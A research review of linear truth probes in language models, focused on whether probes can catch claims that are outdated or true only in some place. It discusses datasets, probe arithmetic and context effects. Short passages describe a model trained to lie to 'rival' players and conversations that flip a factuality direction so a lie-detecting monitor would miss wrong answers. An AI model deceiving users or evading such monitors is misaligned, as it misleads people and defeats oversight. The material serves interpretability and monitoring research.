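Labels can rule out properties like "Banana", but only if the labeled statements include some where the property doesn't match the truth. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. A typical true statement is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false statements by substituting a value from another row of the same table. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements, mostly from fixed templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built three newer sets about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words, and required each statement to have a truth value that doesn't depend on context.

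These choices were reasonable. If a probe fails on a hard or ambiguous statement, the model may not know the answer, so the failure is weak evidence about how the model represents truth. However, the choices also removed the dates and places that a test of scope would need to vary.

Some of the labels a probe receives depend on time or place, but neither the statement nor its single label gives a date or jurisdiction. "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" is true only while the company stays there. Marks and Tegmark's set labels "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, while a Russian atlas published after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 would put the city in Russia. The approved uses of a drug also differ between countries.

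Azaria and Mitchell ran into the problem when they had OPT write its own statements. All three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. A probe that classified the sentence as true because it holds in winter would have been scored as wrong.

Marks and Tegmark separated truth from one other property that a probe might detect, the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2 rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some true/false sets of this kind. But Marks and Tegmark say they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because their true statements are also commonly believed. This distinction matters for outdated claims, which may have been both true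 and commonly believed for years.

### Why the labels can't pick out one kind of truth

The table below applies the four possible truth signals to four training sentences, two of which include a year. As before, the source is a Pennsylvania newspaper from 2018, the cutoff is September 2022, and the reader is in Pittsburgh in 2024. Only a signal for truth at the date and place in the prompt uses the year in the sentence. The other three depend on whether Wolf is governor at their own date.

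| Training sentence | Source's context | Training cutoff | Date and place in the prompt | Reader now | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| "The city of Baghdad is in China" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| "In 2020, Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | True |
| "In 2012, Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | False |

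The sentences about Paris and Baghdad fit all four columns. Ten thousand more like them would make the probe's estimate steadier, but they would also fit all four, so the labels still wouldn't determine which kind of truth the probe learns. The 2020 sentence rules out truth for the reader now, and the 2012 sentence, from before Wolf took office, rules out truth in the source's context and truth at the cutoff. Both years fall before the cutoff, so the model could have learned the right answers, and the two-worlds argument doesn't apply.

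Two dated sentences are still not enough, because a probe could fit them by treating "2012" as a sign of falsehood. Adding "In 2012, Tom Corbett was the governor of Pennsylvania", labeled true, would prevent this. Adding "In 2020, Tom Wolf was the governor of Ohio", labeled false, would prevent a probe from fitting the examples while ignoring place.

A small calculation shows what can happen to a mass-mean probe trained without dated sentences. Suppose one entry of the hidden state tracks truth in the source's context, with a value of 3 for true and −3 for false, and another tracks truth at the date and place in the prompt more faintly, with 1 and −1. The average true sentence is then (3, 1) and the average false one is (−3, −1), so

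θ = (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2).

For the 2012 sentence about Wolf, the hidden state is (3, −1). The product θ·h is 18 − 2 = 16, and σ(16) is almost exactly 1. The probe therefore classifies the sentence as true with near certainty, even though the second entry of the hidden state correctly marks it as false. So a network may still have a better signal when a truth probe classifies stale claims as true.

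Adding a few dated sentences to the training set would barely help this probe. Suppose a share f of the true sentences, and the same share of the false ones, are dated sentences on which the two entries disagree. The averages then give θ = (6 − 12f, 2), and the product for the 2012 sentence becomes 3(6 − 12f) − 2 = 16 − 36f. The probe classifies the sentence as false only when this product is negative, so f must be above 4/9, or about 44%. Logistic regression could need far fewer such sentences, because it adjusts its weights to fit individual labels instead of relying on averages.

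These numbers are invented, and a real network may not have two such separate entries. If the network's only truth signal were for truth at the date and place in the prompt, training a probe on sentences about Paris and Baghdad would be enough to find it.

### Why a truth direction might form at all

A language model is trained to predict the next word whether or not the text is true, so it is not obvious why it would keep track of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking truth helps prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who has called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to describe the Earth as flat.

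They tested the idea on a tiny network with one layer. Each training example had two subjects, x and x′, followed by their attributes y and y′, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict y′ better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

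H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per example.

A true/false label carries 1 bit of information when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned to distinguish true examples from false ones. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and a linear separation between true and false appeared fairly suddenly after about 7,500. According to the paper's analysis, the network compares the stored attribute with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two vectors cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

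The evidence from real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of events as "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But in annotations of this type, the label normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened. The event in "The talks did not take place" would get this label even if the sentence were true. So the figure shows that denials cluster, while the theory is about false statements clustering. A test on Llama-3-8B fits the theory better. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word about 4.6 times less probable.

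Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test old or foreign documents that are consistent with one another, so the prediction that follows is an inference from this account.

In that setup, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Wolf had held the office for eight years. For a model trained soon afterward, documents that describe Wolf as governor would heavily outnumber those that describe Shapiro as governor, so a truth direction formed this way would probably still count "Wolf" as true.

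Old documents also differ from the random falsehoods in the experiment because their outdated claims help predict one another. In the tiny network's training data, one wrong attribute gives no clue to the next. In a Pennsylvania newspaper from 2018, however, "Governor Wolf" makes "President Trump" and "Attorney General Shapiro" more likely, since those men held those offices then. It is therefore useful to track when and where such text comes from. Suppose 80% of the documents about a set of changed facts are old and 20% are recent, and each group agrees on its own set of answers. Knowing a document's group would reduce uncertainty about each fact by up to H₂(0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits. The same reasoning applies to an Ohio legal guide, where the rule on recording calls appears among other Ohio rules.

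The account suggests that a network will learn some signal for period and place, but may keep it separate from the truth direction and group old claims with true ones. This prediction could be wrong for real models, because later articles call Wolf "the former governor", which could teach a network to connect the old claim with its date. One test would be to train the same tiny network on two consistent sets of facts plus some random falsehoods, then check which side of the truth direction the older set falls on.

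### How far truth probes generalize

After the early results of 2022 and 2023, critics soon found that SAPLMA failed on statements containing "not". Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the language models were mainly at fault. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. All four generalized on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but none did on any topic for the much smaller Llama-2-7B. The test was lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

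A probe trained on simple statements also helped filter trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, though it missed most of the wrong ones. Of the model's answers, 55.3% were right, compared with 64.1% of those the probe accepted. By these figures, the probe removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result for negation also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way did well on both kinds of statement. A probe from an early layer can therefore score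 very well while detecting something other than truth, perhaps a close association between "Paris" and "France".

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. Their probes worked well on two facts joined by "and", but much less well on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also became much less reliable when there were two or three.

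Checking whether Wolf was governor in 2012 may be closer to counting than to simple recall. The model has to retrieve the dates of a term and compare them with the year in the sentence, or else have learned the link between Wolf and each year separately. If it makes the comparison, the result may appear only in later layers, or not in a form that a linear probe can read. A layer chosen because it works best for capitals could then be the wrong place to look. (The text before a statement matters as well: with "Is the following correct?" in front, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one.)

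More generally, how well a truth probe works depends on how the statement is written. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish. It measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the words a low probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the original versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but this fell steadily as the text became less familiar. The same decline occurred in all four model families tested.

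Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set, which rules out a mismatch between training and test styles as the cause of the drop. True and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states. Some loss is natural when heavy typos obscure a word, but it also occurred for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

This makes it harder to detect stale and out-of-place claims, because old laws and foreign rules often come in unfamiliar wording. If a probe gives a low score to a repealed nineteenth-century statute, the cause may be the repeal or only the old-fashioned wording. A fair comparison would use the same modern sentence and change only the date or jurisdiction it applies to. None of these generalization tests did that; they changed the wording, logic, topic or number of steps.

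### Why "neither" is not "no longer"

A probe with only two answers has to call every statement true or false, including those about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third answer. Let K stand for what the model has learned in training, and p for a statement. Their definitions are:

- True: P(p | K) reaches a chosen threshold.
- False: P(not p | K) reaches a chosen threshold.
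- Neither: both probabilities fall short.

Statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", served as training examples for the third category, "neither". The probe examines every token in a statement instead of only the last one, and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. Across 16 models, it generalized better than the two-way probes, which often confidently labeled statements about invented cities true or false, even with an added option to abstain. The directions for true and false weren't exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

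The "neither" label would not flag an outdated claim such as "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania." It applies to claims about things the model has learned nothing about, such as Staakess. If training stopped in 2022, the model has learned a great deal about Wolf, and nearly all of it supports the claim that he is governor, so these definitions would class the claim as true.

A model trained on documents from before and after the handover might split its probability more evenly between the claim and its negation. Suppose it gives each a probability of 0.5, and both thresholds are 0.7. The claim would count as "neither", the same verdict that Staakess gets, although here the evidence conflicts and for Staakess there is none. The user therefore couldn't tell from the verdict whether to update the answer or discard it. A conflict between Ohio's recording rule and Pennsylvania's could have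 the same effect.

*Does It Know?* comes closer to the question of time. It adds an "uncertain" class to contrast-consistent search and introduces TYMES, a set of timestamped true and falsified facts from news articles. Researchers can select facts dated after a model's training cutoff and check whether the probe classifies them as uncertain. This is a sensible test of whether the probe can detect the limits of the model's knowledge.

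For a stale claim, however, the relevant date is when it stopped being true. A report of Shapiro's inauguration in January 2023 would be new to a model trained until September 2022, so "uncertain" would be a reasonable verdict. The claim that Wolf is governor was already in the training data, so a probe could pass every test on later news and still classify it as true. A test for claims that are no longer true would need an end date for each fact as well as a timestamp, so that the same claim could appear with the label "true" before the end date and "false" after it.

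## Experiments that place the same statement in different contexts

A direct test for stale claims would change only the text around a sentence, so that the sentence is true in one case and false in the other. Three studies come close to this by keeping a statement fixed and varying the text before it. In such experiments, a useful truth signal should change when the new text changes whether the statement is true, but not when the new text is irrelevant.

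### Relevant, unrelated and scrambled premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, began this line of work with pairs of premises and hypotheses. In one pair, the premises are that New York lies in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The hypothesis is that New York has its shortest period of daylight in June, which the premises contradict. Each hypothesis appeared in five versions:

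- after a premise that the text calls correct (affirmed)
- after the same premise, which the text now calls incorrect (negated)
- after an unrelated premise
- after a premise with random letters in place of its own
- with no premise

The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise makes to the probe's score for the hypothesis:

PE = p(hypothesis after the affirmed premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

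A probe's score for a hypothesis should rise after a premise that supports it and fall after one that contradicts it. Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for school science hypotheses without premises. On new hypotheses, its average score still moved as expected, from 0.50 with no premise to 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

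Four error scores measure how consistently it moved. Each is a multiple of the premise effect, so a score of 1 means a change as large as a relevant premise causes.

| Error | What should happen to the score | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | It stays put after a scrambled premise | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| E2 | It stays put after an unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 |
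| E3 | A negated premise doesn't push it the same way as an affirmed one | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| E4 | It is the same after a negated premise as after an affirmed one | 1.36 | 1.16 |

The main weakness appears in the first two rows, where a string of random letters shifted the score of the probe trained without premises about as much as a relevant fact did. These errors measure the size of a shift, not its direction, so they don't mean that random letters made hypotheses look true. Training with premises roughly halved E1.

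E3 and E4 reflect opposite expectations, so no probe can score zero on both. E3 is low if the model treats the text as true, and E4 is low if the model relies on its own assessment of the premise. The probes in the table fit the E3 expectation better. Treating the text as true helps when the prompt contains a report of Josh Shapiro's inauguration but hurts when it contains an old article about Governor Wolf. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, this tendency was stronger after instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) than before.

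Probes did worse on sentences about pictures that the model couldn't see. For hypotheses that the premise supported, the average score of a probe trained without premises rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the text called the premise correct, and even further, to 0.71, when it called the premise incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the wording of these hypotheses gives away the answers and the probe had partly learned those clues.

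They also changed the hidden states of Llama-2-13B directly. Moving those of an affirmed premise toward "false" along the truth direction lowered the scores of hypotheses the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of hypotheses it contradicted. Where one sentence lies along the truth direction therefore partly determines where the next one lies.

### How far context turns the truth direction

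A probe trained without context assumes that the truth direction stays the same when context arrives. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far it turns. They gave four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a statement with instructions to support it or to refute it, each with and without a relevant passage. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counts as "true", and the reverse counts as "false". For each statement, the truth vector is the difference between the two hidden states just before the model responds:

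v = h(true) − h(false)

The angle between the vector with context, v_c, and the one without, v_n, is

θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) ).

If a probe points along v_n and the context rotates the vector by θ without changing its length, the probe's separation between true and false statements is multiplied by cos θ. The separation falls to half at 60° and to zero at 90°. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

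In all four models, the angle between the two vectors changed in three phases across the layers. In the early layers the vectors were almost perpendicular, probably because those layers handle word forms and grammar more than meaning. The angle then fell sharply, though never to zero, and reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and at layers 20 to 25 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. After that it levelled off or rose again, depending on the data. Context also tended to lengthen the vector, which moves true and false statements further apart. In Llama's final layer the vector lengthened on seven of the eight datasets, but results for the other models were mixed.

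The angle was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what a model had presumably learned than when it agreed. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. The dataset was designed around the knowledge of larger models, so the tested models may not have learned all of the facts in it. For a model trained until September 2022, a report of Shapiro's inauguration would be a contradicting passage, so a large angle might indicate a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. A forged report would also contradict its memory, so the angle can't show whether the prompt or the memory is right.

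A large angle θ also doesn't show that a statement has changed from true to false. Reversing a statement's label would reverse both vectors, and since (−v_c) · (−v_n) = v_c · v_n, Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained the same angles even if every label in their data had been wrong. The angle measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Separate probes, which did use the labels, could classify the statements, most accurately in the middle layers.

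Two of the datasets are loosely related to place. One has 982 geographic fact checks. On these, relevant passages turned Llama's vector significantly further than four of five kinds of random text did, by about 3 to 7 degrees, but made no significant difference to the angle in the two smallest models. The other has 500 passages describing legal bills. The bills did not turn the vector significantly further than random text in any of the 20 comparisons (four models and five kinds of random text). Adarsh and colleagues attribute this to dense legal language. The task was to decide whether a bill was relevant to a company, so it doesn't test whether a model knows where or when a law applies.

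### Conversations that invert the verdict

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used whole conversations as the context. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, from Google. They wrote generic yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and questions about the topic of each conversation. Each question appeared once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the answer. Logistic regression on the generic questions then gave a "factuality" direction. With φ as the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, the margin is

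margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)].

The sum is over all questions in a set. The margin is positive when correct answers score higher overall and negative when wrong answers do.

A short prompt reversed the first version of this direction, making the margin negative on science questions outside the training set. In the prompt, the user declared "opposite day", and two sample questions followed with wrong answers. The classifier may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts, labeled by the real facts, to the training data and used the more robust direction that resulted.

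They then replayed two conversations that other models had written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

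| Questions about | Conversation | Correct with no conversation | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | Chakras | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| The model's identity | Consciousness | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |

The topic sets were probably small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 18 questions on chakras and 22 on consciousness. The answer key for consciousness is also disputable, because it treats a model's denial of experience as correct. The chakras result is harder to dismiss. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models (2025)* defines a "belief shift" as a change in a model's stated answers or actions after it takes in more context. In the chakras conversation, the internal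 signal shifted along with the answers. A monitor that flags answers the model internally represents as false would have flagged few of these answers, although all of them were wrong.

Conversations that Gemma produced itself had much the same result as the replayed ones. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Explicit fiction had far less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more. When an exchange was added in which the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered but did not rise above zero.

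Larger models shifted more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, was less reliable still. After a conversation, its probes often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, in which the hidden states adjust to the model's part in the conversation without a lasting change in the model's knowledge. The swings during the argument and the partial recovery after self-criticism fit that account. The researchers note that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and that asking a question may itself shift the role. They also measured factuality after the answer, so the measurements can't show that the direction causes the answer. In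 a separate experiment, they pushed hidden states before the answer in a direction that normally favors "Yes". The push favored "No" after the chakras conversation but still favored "Yes" after the consciousness conversation, and the mechanism remains unknown.

### True in this context, or sayable in it

These results are consistent with two interpretations of a truth signal that depends on context. The signal may track whether the statement is true in the situation the prompt describes, as scope-relative truth requires. Or it may track what a speaker in that conversation would be expected to assert, in which case it would accept "Wolf" in 2024 if everyone in the conversation took it for granted.

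The premise effect favors the first reading, because scores rose after supporting facts and fell after contradicting ones. Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on plain factual statements worked on answers based on a supplied passage. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for ordinary facts worked on facts inside fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor, and that probes for fictional facts worked on ordinary ones. Statements about Frodo depend on a story for their truth, much as statements about Wolf depend on a date.

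Another experiment by Ying and colleagues does not clearly support either reading. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this instruction with true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as lies because these went against what the user expected. On these labels, a probe that followed literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would be near 1. Ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55. But a probe trained on all of the study's datasets together also did well on this one, so the hidden states contain a direction that reverses when the prompt calls for falsehoods, which is close to a signal for what is sayable.

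The chakras conversation favors the second reading, since nothing in it changed the facts about chakras. But the first reading could still hold if role-play creates a pretend world in which the claims are true, as Frodo's journey is true in the novel. The weak effect of the stories is compatible with this explanation, because the user asked about the real world after the story was over, when a signal for truth in context should have returned to normal. The argument between two copies is harder to explain this way. Both copies were discussing the same question about the same world and couldn't both be right, yet the direction marked the claims of whichever copy was speaking as true. The second reading therefore seems better for that signal.

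It need not hold for every signal in the network. In Llama-3-8B, false sentences lower the probability of the next correct word. Ravfogel and colleagues found that pushing the hidden states toward "true" tended to raise that probability again. The fact was therefore still encoded in the model, but the surrounding text had reduced its influence.

### Separating the two readings

In ordinary conversation, the true answer is usually also the expected one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a simple game in which the prompt states a secret, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true and expected answers always agree, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either. On rival trials, they are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the expected answer is 1 minus its AUROC for truth. In a model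 that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained only on ally trials had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked the truth perfectly, though it also had more training data.

A date can separate truth from acceptance in the same way. Take the sentence "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" and a model whose training data extend well past the handover in January 2023. Four prompts cover the combinations:

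| Date in the prompt | What the speakers assume | Signal for truth in context | Signal for what is sayable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wolf is governor | High | High |
| 2020 | Wolf is not governor | High | Low |
| 2024 | Wolf is governor | Low | High |
| 2024 | Wolf is not governor | Low | Low |

The first and last rows can't tell the two signals apart, so the experiment depends on the middle ones. Suppose a probe's average scores, from top to bottom, are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Two differences summarize them:

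- effect of truth = ½[(0.9 + 0.3) − (0.8 + 0.1)] = 0.15
- effect of acceptance = ½[(0.9 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.1)] = 0.65

This invented probe would mostly track what the speakers accept. If the effects were reversed, it would be a much better candidate for detecting stale answers.

These experiments need a control in which the date or place changes but whether the statement is true does not. The sentence about Harrisburg as the state capital works as a control for date because it is true in both years. A control for place can use the statement "You may record this call without asking the other person". Its score should drop when the caller moves from Columbus to Pittsburgh, but not from Columbus to Cleveland, which is also in Ohio. If the score drops for both moves, it is responding to the change of city and not to the law.

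The prompts should concern the real Pennsylvania, because in an alternate history Wolf might truly be governor in 2024. They should also leave out Shapiro's name, because a probe could detect a retained copy of it. The successful probe in Jayabahu's main experiments may have detected a copy of the secret this way, since the prompt stated it.

The same trained probe should score all four prompts. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a probe retrained for a new prompt and one carried over from another prompt were both perfect on ally trials. On the same rival trials, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had one of 0.986. Training on all four combinations would also help but may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues trained their direction to withstand opposite day, and the chakras conversation still reversed it. So the test should include kinds of social pressure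 that the training prompts lack, such as a user who insists that Wolf is still in office.

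## Interventions that locate time inside the network

A probe that scored all four of those prompts correctly would show that the hidden states contain the right information, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers added a vector to the network's hidden states to flip one tile from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves then fitted the altered board. This showed that the network relies on the tile's encoded state, whereas a probe could only have shown that the state was encoded.

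Research on time uses three such methods:

- Patching copies a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another.
- Knockout, or ablation, blocks or zeroes part of the network.
- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to push the output in some direction.

Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's vector separately.

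### Two versions of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured in two ways what a model treats as the present. First they gave it the words "In [year] there" and looked at the next verb. After "In 1960 there" the likely verb is "was", and after "In 2060 there" it is "will". The associative current year is the first year for which

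P(is, are, will) > P(was, were).

In 13 base models, which have only learned to predict text, the verb method's estimate of the training cutoff was off by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts versions of the same texts from different dates, was off by 2.71 years. Eight of the verb method's estimates were too early and one was too late.

This "now" seems to come from the tenses that writers use with each year. OLMo 2, an open model, trains in two stages on different data. Between the stages, the associative year of its two smaller versions rose from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024. The year implied by a simple count of the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in the training text also rose, from 2020 to 2024.

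Van Adrichem and colleagues then searched the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for a single direction u, of length 1, that controls the tense. Take a hidden state h₁ from a prompt about 1960 and h₂ from a prompt about 2050. The swap replaces only the part of h₁ that lies along u:

h′ = h₁ + (u·h₂ − u·h₁)u.

The swap replaces h₁'s component along the unit vector u with h₂'s. If u·h₁ = −2 and u·h₂ = 3, for example, it adds 5u to h₁ and changes nothing else. If the network uses this direction to choose the tense, "was" should change to "will". Such a direction was found at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22.

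The controls support this result. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share where both years required the same tense anyway. The search found nothing in a network with random weights, and swapping in states from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed. But states from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers, and this fell to 35% by layer 22. The direction seems to start as a signal for any number that looks like a year and become more specific to dates in later layers.

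The swap changes the year mentioned in the prompt but not the year the model treats as the present. It shows that the network sorts years into past and non-past and uses the result. The network would sort 2024 the same way whether the sentence was about Tom Wolf or Harrisburg.

The declarative current year is the year the model gives when asked for the current year, averaged over ten prompts. For the base version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the answers averaged 2011 with a spread of 15 years. After instruction fine-tuning, the answer was always 2023. Moving every year in the fine-tuning data forward by 200 changed the answer to 2223.

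Knockouts suggest that the verb task and stating the current year don't share a pathway. For the verb task, the parts that mattered were at the year and the final token. For the stated year, they varied with the wording, so "Date today:" and "What is the current year?" depended on different tokens and layers. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The measure tracked only the first three digits ("202"), so it could have missed a component that determines the last digit.

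The difference matters in practice because developers often put today's date in the system prompt. The researchers tried "The current year is [year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 and counted how often each measure matched the target exactly.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1), fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
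| Gemma 3 (4) | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27) | 100% | 53.3% |

For OLMo 2, 1.7% is six target years, and the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. The largest Qwen model did best, but neither family improved steadily with size. The exact-match test is strict: a model that moved from 2024 to 1951 when told it was 1950 would fail. Some of the larger models may therefore have responded to the prompt more than the table suggests. In Perry's terms, the prompt supplies the date that "now" refers to, and a model can repeat that date while still using verb tenses that fit a different "now".

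A weight edit aimed at the verbs brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. The gap between the two years may help explain why, in *ViAdminShift*, a date in the system prompt changed answers about Vietnam's provinces much less than a date in the question did, though nobody has tested that link.

A model can place the present roughly correctly and still give outdated facts. Judging by their choice of verbs, the base versions of OLMo 2 placed the present within a year of their cutoff. Yet on the study's 18 recurring facts, they gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%.

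Models may also use a third "now". In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. Larger models distinguished most sharply between years near the present and treated distant years as similar to each other. The year of sharpest distinction ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. In several models, a group of neurons that respond to years was least active for years near the present. But Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 for most of their analysis and didn't intervene on the neurons, so this is weak evidence that the models use a third "now".

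### How a year in the question selects the answer

When a question names a year, the model has to use that year instead of its own "now". In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that do this. They estimated how much each connection in three small chat models contributed to correct answers. A few heads mattered for dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for undated facts, such as the color of the inside of a fruit. They called these temporal heads and found two in Llama-2-7B and one each in Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. Then they set the output of those heads to zero and measured the average probability of the right answer.

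| Model | Dated facts, before → after | Undated facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The contrast is real but varies widely between categories of fact. Phi-3-mini's loss comes almost entirely from questions about defense budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, its average for dated facts would fall only from 29.1% to 28.4%. In Llama-2, about half of the loss comes from 33 cases about the highest-grossing film in a country. For presidents, the probability fell from 80.7% to 75.6%. Temporal heads therefore contribute to dated recall, but the models retain most of it without them.

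With the temporal heads turned off, Llama-2 more often preferred a president from another year, especially near a handover. This resembles a stale answer, but every candidate had held the office during the period studied, so the model had no invented names to choose from. Park and colleagues also took a head's output from prompts the model answered correctly and added it to prompts it had answered incorrectly. In one example, this changed "Vladimir Putin" to the correct "Dmitry Medvedev". The head that most often corrected the answer was one of Llama-2's two temporal heads.

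Feed-forward blocks also carry information about dates. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, split the blocks of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into features that each respond to a narrow kind of input. Some responded to one particular year, and others to events of a period, such as the coronavirus pandemic. Another 31 responded to years in general, and reversing these nearly erased the effect of the date. For questions about 2020, a score for word overlap with the expected answers fell from 0.91 to 0.38, below the 0.51 for questions that used relative wording instead of a year. Reversing 31 random features lowered the score to 0.74, so part of the drop was not specific to the year features.

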